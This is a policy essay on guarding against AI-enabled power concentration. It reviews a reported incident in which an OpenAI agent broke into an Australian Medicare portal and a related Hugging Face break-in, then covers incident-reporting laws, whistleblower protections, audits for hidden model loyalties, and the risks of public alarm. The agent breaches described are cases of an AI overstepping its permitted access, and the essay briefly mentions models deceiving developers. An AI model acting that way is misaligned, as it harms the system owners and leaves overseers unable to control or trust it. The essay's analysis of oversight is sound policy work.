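| OpenAI tells the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
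| The prime minister's office finds out | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| The public finds out | 19 to 24 September | 5 |

For perhaps half of that time, OpenAI itself did not know about the breach. It found out only because the Hugging Face incident led it to review billions of earlier test and training runs. A reporting deadline would not have helped at this stage, because OpenAI didn't yet know there was anything to report, but closer monitoring of the agents while they worked might have helped.

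OpenAI then chose to wait 29 days before reporting the incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account, and later accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. When it did report the incident, it wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.

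The government added two more weeks to the delay. Its security team took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and messages between government staff show they worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached!*). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), and the company apologised four days later (OpenAI, 2026, *How we will do better for Australia*).

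This breach did little direct harm, but a similar delay could matter much more if a company were pulling ahead of competitors who had been only a few months behind.

### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations for the models it considers riskiest.

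| Law | What companies publish | What they send to officials | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Incidents; summaries of risks from internal models, normally every three months | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same, plus a list of major owners | 72 hours |
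| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, but the safety framework is not due until 2028; a redacted yearly audit, also from 2028 | Incidents; the audit | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, with duties on these models since August 2025 | A summary of the data used in training | Incidents; technical documents on request | "Without undue delay" |

The three state laws also require companies to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts lives at immediate risk.

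The public sees the least about internal models. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), companies send summaries of internal risks confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Californians cannot obtain these summaries or the incident reports through the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must write a yearly report on incidents without naming companies, so readers will not be able to tell whether one company was responsible for several of them. New York State Senate's *Section 1422. Reporting* (2026) gives both kinds of report the same exemption in New York, where yearly reports start in 2028.

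An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required companies to publish their risk assessments of internal models and, from 2030, to undergo independent audits. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, lists the removal of both requirements among the changes that legislators made to satisfy opponents.

Deadlines also matter only for incidents that the law covers. California's law covers an incident only if it killed or injured someone, caused at least $1 billion in damage, or involved a model deceiving its developer in a way that made a catastrophe much more likely. State officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The Medicare breach probably would not qualify either. New York's definition is similar, so its 72-hour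 rule probably would not have shortened OpenAI's 29-day delay. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to property and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, with no minimum number of victims. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face the fine. But the extent to which the AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally is less clear, and the act excludes AI used solely for defence or national security.

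New York comes closest to requiring disclosure about control. New York State Senate's *Section 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires privately held developers to name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company. The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but it is unclear whether the list must include their owners. Ownership also doesn't always show who controls a company, because a founder with few shares may hold most of the votes.

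New York could require more disclosure without passing another law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) allows the responsible office to add reporting or publication duties that improve safety and transparency. The office might be able to require each company to publish how many people can use its strongest model without the normal safeguards, if it could show that the number matters for safety.

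None of these laws would reveal much about a head of government. SB 53 excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A president could buy AI systems for the army, and the supplier might not have to tell California anything about whose instructions those systems follow. Congress could require that information, and so could the army's purchasing rules.

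Supporters of these laws see them as a first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. Disclosure is a sensible response to it, since a reporting rule is much easier to correct than a ban. The paper also says California should make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and the two break-ins suggest that it currently does not.

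### Whistleblowers and auditors

Officials can miss what a company leaves out of its reports, so they need help from people inside it. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but it covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, but not reports to journalists.

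*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises these limits. "Illusion" is a little strong, because California's general employment law still protects any employee who reports lawbreaking to the authorities. The gap is in protection for reporting conduct that is dangerous but legal. Suppose an engineer discovers that the chief executive has cut off everyone else's access to the company's best model. That would be an important sign of concentrated power, but it might break no law and put no lives at risk.

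Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, though the state's general law protects workers who report a danger to public health or safety. The EU offers more protection through its whistleblower rules, which have covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect contractors and former employees, and let people go public if officials fail to act in time.

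However, whistleblowing depends on human staff. Forethought warns that AI could one day develop weapons without any workers who might report it. As a company automates more of its research, fewer people will witness it, and the public will have to rely more on outside inspectors.

Illinois is the first state to require such inspections. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the findings within 30 days of receiving them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The White House accord also calls for outside auditors, but no law backs it up.

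The Illinois auditors will check whether companies obey the law and follow their own safety frameworks. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as a real advance over trusting companies' promises. But unless a company's framework forbids it, the chief executive could take sole control of its strongest system and the company could still pass every audit. An audit for concentration of power would have to examine who can give the systems orders, and search their training data and code for signs of secret loyalties.

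### How the information reaches citizens

Few people will read a safety framework, so most citizens depend on others to do it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared OpenAI's published commitments with its actions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's finding that the company had not published risk assessments it had promised, including some on loss of control. Under California's SB 53, breaking a published commitment can now be illegal, which makes such comparisons more powerful. But only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog still has to persuade that office to act.

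Legislators uncovered much of what Australians know about the Medicare breach. At a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, they questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, but not its chief executive (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). In November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked for documents, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which showed delays by the government as well as by OpenAI.

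Freedom of information laws can uncover more ordinary dealings. Australia's industry department released a "commercially confidential" email in which OpenAI told officials it would soon open an Australian office (DISR, 2026). The company planned to offer the story to one journalist as an exclusive, and invited a minister to comment. This isn't sinister, but it shows how a company can influence its own coverage. In California and New York, a journalist could not use a freedom of information request to get an incident report.

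Courts can force companies to hand over documents they would not otherwise publish. During the US government's case against Google, the public learned that the company had paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. That case took years, so court disclosures are more useful for explaining how a company became powerful than for giving early warning.

### When published information changes behaviour

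Studies of other industries suggest that disclosure can improve companies' conduct even when customers have no alternative supplier. In the late 1990s, a federal rule made larger water suppliers mail customers a yearly water quality report. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that the rule reduced violations by 30% to 44% among those that had to mail reports. Households could not switch supplier, so the companies were probably responding to embarrassment and the threat of complaints. This is encouraging for AI, where customers may also have few alternatives.

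Where the information appears also matters. A 2010 law required American mine owners with publicly traded shares to include their safety records in their financial reports, although a regulator had already published the same records online. Hans Christensen and colleagues compared these mines with others and found that injuries fell by more than a tenth. The new reports put the records in front of investors who had probably never visited the regulator's website.

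Later research has contradicted some apparent successes of disclosure. Los Angeles County made restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998, and an early study credited the grades with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning. Daniel Ho and colleagues later found that a salmonella outbreak just before the change explained the fall. Disclosure can also do harm. David Dranove and colleagues found that when New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, hospitals began to avoid the sickest patients, whose health suffered as a result.

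AI companies could similarly avoid tests that might produce bad results. California asks for a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, which gives a company some reason to assess less. The law partly guards against this by requiring companies to follow frameworks, but the companies write those frameworks themselves.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil conclude in *Full Disclosure* that published information works best when it fits into decisions people already make. A long framework on a company's website does not fit into any of those decisions. The nurse's hospital could ask every AI supplier how it would report a breach, and compare the answers before signing a contract. A town voting on a data centre could print the owner's share of national computing power in the voters' pamphlet.

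### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to keep their models' parameters and training methods secret, but citizens don't need either to follow the five warning signs. Some of the figures citizens do need would still help competitors. If a company suddenly moved most of its chips to training, its rivals might guess that a new model was coming. Publishing the figures six months late would make them less useful to rivals, but it would also delay any warning to citizens.

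Security is a more serious objection. If OpenAI had published how its agent got into the Medicare website before the agency repaired it, criminals could have copied the method. Researchers who find a software flaw commonly give the software's maker about 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. The risk of copying justifies telling the victim privately first, but not waiting 29 days to do so.

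California's legislators exempted incident reports from the public records law because the reports could contain information that would threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Some details could do that, but the exemption covers whole reports and never expires. The law that created the exemption lets companies black out only sensitive passages in the documents they publish, and requires them to explain why as far as they safely can and to keep the full version for five years. Legislators could treat incident reports the same way once the immediate danger had passed.

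Military secrecy is harder to overcome, since an enemy could exploit details of how an army uses AI. But a government can publish the rules its military AI must follow without revealing its operations. Knowing that a robot must obey the courts if a president defies them would help citizens a great deal and an enemy very little.

Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that state officials exchange confidential reports securely through a system that financial regulators already use. This would help states spot patterns, but the information would stay with officials, and a head of government might be the person citizens most need to watch. California allows its officials to pass incident reports to the legislature but doesn't require it. If the law required them to share the reports with a committee that included opposition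 members, at least some readers would have a reason to object.

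## Could raising the alarm backfire?

Telling more people about AI power concentration could make it more likely. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the world's most pressing but advises most people not to work on it directly for now, partly because clumsy efforts could do harm.

### Ideas and scrambles

One fear is that warnings will give ambitious people ideas, and there is at least one documented case of this. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, the future al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

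The general idea of an AI-enabled power grab is already public, and a president or chief executive who wants more power can think of it without press coverage. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État*, a practical handbook, has been on sale since 1968. Knowing that a weapon is possible is also far from having one, which is why Al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack. There is a stronger case against publishing detailed methods, such as how to hide a loyalty in a model so that auditors miss it. 80,000 Hours similarly considers work on transparency and audits harder to misuse than detailed descriptions of the threat.

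Warnings could also start a scramble for power, in which people try to seize it before someone else does. For example, fear that one laboratory would dominate AI helped create two more, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI's founders started the company in 2015 partly because they feared that Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind, would control the most powerful AI. In a 2017 email later made public in a lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, told Elon Musk that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). He worried that the structure Musk wanted could make Musk the dictator. Musk left and later founded xAI.

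Two extra competitors may have spread power more widely, but they also sped up the race. In any case, the founders knew the field well and acted years before most voters had thought about AI, so keeping the public uninformed would not have stopped them.

Public alarm could still add to an AI race between countries. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump voters were especially keen to keep the lead. People who hear that AI could give one government lasting control may decide they want that government to be their own.

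### Moving power to the government

Limits on AI companies usually give officials more authority, and officials can misuse it. Television licences had the ordinary purpose of stopping broadcasters from interfering with one another's signals. But in September 1972, President Richard Nixon's taping system recorded him saying that the *Washington Post*, which was investigating Watergate, would have trouble renewing its licences. Some of his associates then challenged the licences of two Florida stations the company owned. The *Post* kept them only after a long and expensive legal fight.

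A government could put far more pressure on a company by threatening to withhold its licence to train advanced AI. A president could also cite the danger of a company coup to justify putting his allies in charge of the laboratories. Most of the risk in nonplus's estimates involves a head of government, so a campaign that weakened companies and strengthened the president could easily increase the overall risk.

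The public seems alert to this danger. The Next Web (2026) reports a Pew finding that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, compared with 59% who doubted that companies would develop it responsibly.

The best reply is to ask for rules that limit everyone. A law requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them, limits both presidents and chief executives. So does an audit whose results go to opposition legislators as well as ministers. A government could still appoint friendly auditors or repeal the law, but such rules give it less to exploit than a licence it can grant or withdraw as it likes.

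### How climate change became a party issue

Before the Kyoto climate treaty of 1997, Democrats and Republicans held much the same beliefs about climate change. In 2000, the share of Democrats who worried a great deal about it was 14 percentage points higher than the share of Republicans, and by 2017 the gap was 49 points, according to Gallup figures in the Breakthrough Institute's *Unbalanced*.

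The best-known explanation for Republican scepticism about climate change is that industry and conservative think tanks spread doubt, as the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue in *Merchants of Doubt*. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) compared nearly 200 opinion polls with news coverage and concluded that Republicans were partly reacting against the Democrats who were raising the alarm. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, released a documentary about climate change in 2006, and the following year he appeared in more than half of Fox News Channel's stories on the subject. In an experiment with 3,000 Americans, Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science became more sceptical of it.

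The experiment shows that a backlash can happen, but not how much of the 49-point gap it explains. Organised doubt may have worked mainly through Republican politicians, whom voters then followed. More than 40% of Republican messages in the news during President Obama's second term opposed climate science or climate policy. Both explanations give politicians a central role, which *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) supports. It found that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more likely to doubt climate change, but no more likely to doubt evolution, which politicians were not arguing about in the same way.

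A partisan fight can still produce a law. Democrats passed the largest American climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in 2022 without any Republican votes. In 2025, Republicans ended many of its tax credits early. A safeguard against AI power concentration would need to last longer than that, because someone planning a power grab could wait for the other party to repeal it.

### Two vaccines

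The hepatitis B virus and the human papillomavirus (HPV) can both spread through sex and cause cancer. American states began requiring the hepatitis B vaccine for schoolchildren with little argument, but the HPV vaccine caused a political fight. Kahan and Landrum (2017), in *A Tale of Two Vaccines*, blame the HPV vaccine's manufacturer. Health officials had handled the hepatitis B vaccine through their usual process, but the manufacturer's decisions moved the HPV vaccine into state legislatures, where people heard about it from politicians they already trusted or disliked.

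Kahan's *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* describes experiments in which people became more divided over the HPV vaccine when they saw signs that rival groups were fighting over it. The comparison between the HPV and hepatitis B vaccines is weaker evidence, because most children get the hepatitis B vaccine as babies, so parents had less reason to connect it with teenage sex.

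Division over one issue may also spread to related ones. After COVID-19 vaccines became widely available, reports of side effects from childhood measles vaccines rose sharply in strongly Republican states but not in strongly Democratic ones (Motta, 2023, *Is partisan conflict over COVID-19 vaccination eroding support for childhood vaccine mandates?*). Motta treats the reports as a rough measure of fear and calls his evidence preliminary, and only one of his four statistical tests met the usual standard for significance. If the same happened with AI, a party fight over data centres could turn some voters against limits on military AI.

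### Is AI going the same way?

Politicians have begun to take sides. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that posts about technology on X by 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October 2026, according to an analysis commissioned by Reset Tech, a non-profit that campaigns for regulation. Republicans are divided, with President Trump backing the industry and Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, pressing for state rules.

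Voters have divided less clearly. The Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that in June 2025 almost identical shares of both parties were more concerned than excited about AI. Since 2024, Republicans have grown warmer toward AI companies and Democrats cooler, according to The Washington Times (2026). Polls differ on which party voters trust more on AI. The YouGov poll that Mills and Curi cite put Democrats ahead, but Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reports a small Republican lead in a *New York Times*/Siena poll from the same month.

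Confidence in regulators seems to depend on who is in office. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern.

The politics of AI in 2026 look a little like those of climate change before Kyoto, when voters broadly agreed and politicians had only begun to choose sides. That agreement didn't last. Agreement on AI may be more durable, because climate policy threatened industries concentrated in Republican states, whereas voters in both parties already suspect AI companies of wanting power.

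### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Early opposition can also lead to rules that people later regret, because those who act early know little about a technology's effects. This problem is part of the Collingridge dilemma, and Europe's policy on genetically modified crops is the most disputed modern example.

In February 1996, British supermarkets began selling paste made from GM tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled and cheap, and they sold well. A month later the government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. That autumn, American GM soya arrived mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers couldn't avoid it. By 1999 supermarkets were removing GM ingredients and several governments were blocking new approvals. The EU approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004. European farmers still grow only one GM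 crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain.

Critics of the policy can point to large benefits that Europe gave up. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37% on average. Emma Kovak and colleagues estimated in 2022 that growing them widely in Europe would reduce greenhouse gas emissions by the equivalent of 7.5% of EU farming emissions, mainly because less land elsewhere would need clearing. People outside Europe may have been harmed too. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American GM maize, partly for fear of losing exports to Europe.

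Defenders reply that Europeans did not go hungry, and that labels gave them a choice they had asked for. Some environmental worries were sound. British field trials published in 2003 found fewer weeds and insects in fields of two GM crops than in fields of their conventional equivalents, but found the opposite for maize. The US National Academies found in 2016 that GM foods were as safe to eat as others, but that American yields had not risen faster since farmers adopted GM crops.

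Many opponents of GM crops worried more about power than about their health. Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues ran discussion groups in five European countries around 2000 and found that people asked who would benefit, who had decided, and who would take responsibility if something went wrong. These were reasonable questions, but the rules dealt mostly with safety. An industry-funded survey in 2011 put the average cost of bringing a new GM trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory work. Few small firms can afford that, so strict safety rules probably strengthened the large seed companies that many campaigners distrusted.

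Europe's privacy law had a similar effect, at least for a time. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and found that the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors a week after enforcement began in 2018. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so Google and Facebook gained market share. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

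Early rules can also be hard to correct. In 2018 the EU's highest court decided that the GM crop law of 2001 covered newer gene-editing methods, and negotiators did not agree to relax the rules for some gene-edited plants until December 2025. Legislators could reduce this risk by giving an early AI law an expiry date, so that its supporters would have to defend it again with better evidence. But a law against AI power concentration might expire just as the public was losing the leverage to renew it.

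### False alarms

If campaigners predict a disaster that doesn't come, people may ignore the next warning. The most useful research is on tornadoes, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people in areas where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much areas differ).

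JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues later surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no such pattern. Respondents did not know their county's false-alarm rate, and those in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they took shelter. Death counts are stronger evidence than survey answers, but places with many false alarms may be dangerous for other reasons. The effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

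AI has already had a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

A correct warning about a rare event will usually look false. If there is a 2% chance each year that someone attempts an AI-enabled power grab, the chance that nobody tries in ten years is about 82% (0.98^10). A campaigner who had judged the risk perfectly would probably spend that decade being told she had exaggerated. If a law she had campaigned for prevented an attempt, she would get no credit for it.

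Warnings may work better if they state the odds. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide whether to salt a town's roads, using frost forecasts and a computer's advice. Telling people the probability of frost improved their decisions, while making false alarms slightly rarer had little effect. Campaigners could also make predictions that people can check sooner, for example that the gap between a company's internal and public models will exceed six months by a given date.

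### What a campaigner can choose

Campaigners have to decide what to call the problem. 80,000 Hours thinks "power concentration" is less provocative than "power grabs", and "checks and balances" is milder still. Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing these phrases, so this is a judgement. The nearest evidence is the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, which tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and those about human extinction had the least.

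Milder language may have a drawback. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy an invented politician's statement about AI and jobs.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to act | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 percentage points | No clear change |
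| Balanced | Up 4.0 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 points | Down 3 points |

None of the statements increased polarisation overall, which is reassuring, but an invented politician can't provoke the reaction that Al Gore did. The effects on policy views had also disappeared about two months later. A sensible compromise is to use "power grab" only for a seizure of control outside the rules, and to describe slower changes in plainer terms.

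Campaigners must also decide whether to blame particular people or companies. Many people are angry at companies, as Navigator's "corrupt elite" question showed. But the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* found that only 44% of voters agreed with Senator Josh Hawley that AI was working to "install a rich and powerful elite", while 60% agreed with Pope Leo that AI's builders should cultivate moral discernment. The two statements differ in too many ways for this gap to show that blame put people off.

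The evidence for proposing a rule is better. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) found that 88% of Democratic voters and 83% of Republican voters supported a guaranteed off switch, and 72% of each supported compulsory safety tests before release. These are safety rules, so support for limiting who controls AI could be lower or more divided. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff studied early state laws on AI and found that respected academics, flexible rules and unusual allies helped both parties agree. In Idaho, the bail industry supported transparency about the software that courts used to assess defendants, because that software threatened its business. The researchers examined only bills that passed, so their findings don't show how often the same approach failed. They also warn that agreement on mild rules may not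 last when stronger ones are proposed.

The last choice is between broad publicity and quiet work with institutions. The hepatitis B vaccine is a good argument for quiet work, but no powerful industry opposed it. AI companies do oppose many limits on their power, and business tends to win when few voters are watching. Quiet work seems most promising on matters such as audit standards and the army's purchasing rules, where officials can already act and may welcome expert help.

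Privately advising officials is much less useful against a head of government who wants more power, because those officials work for him. Legislators, judges and voters would have to know about the danger too.
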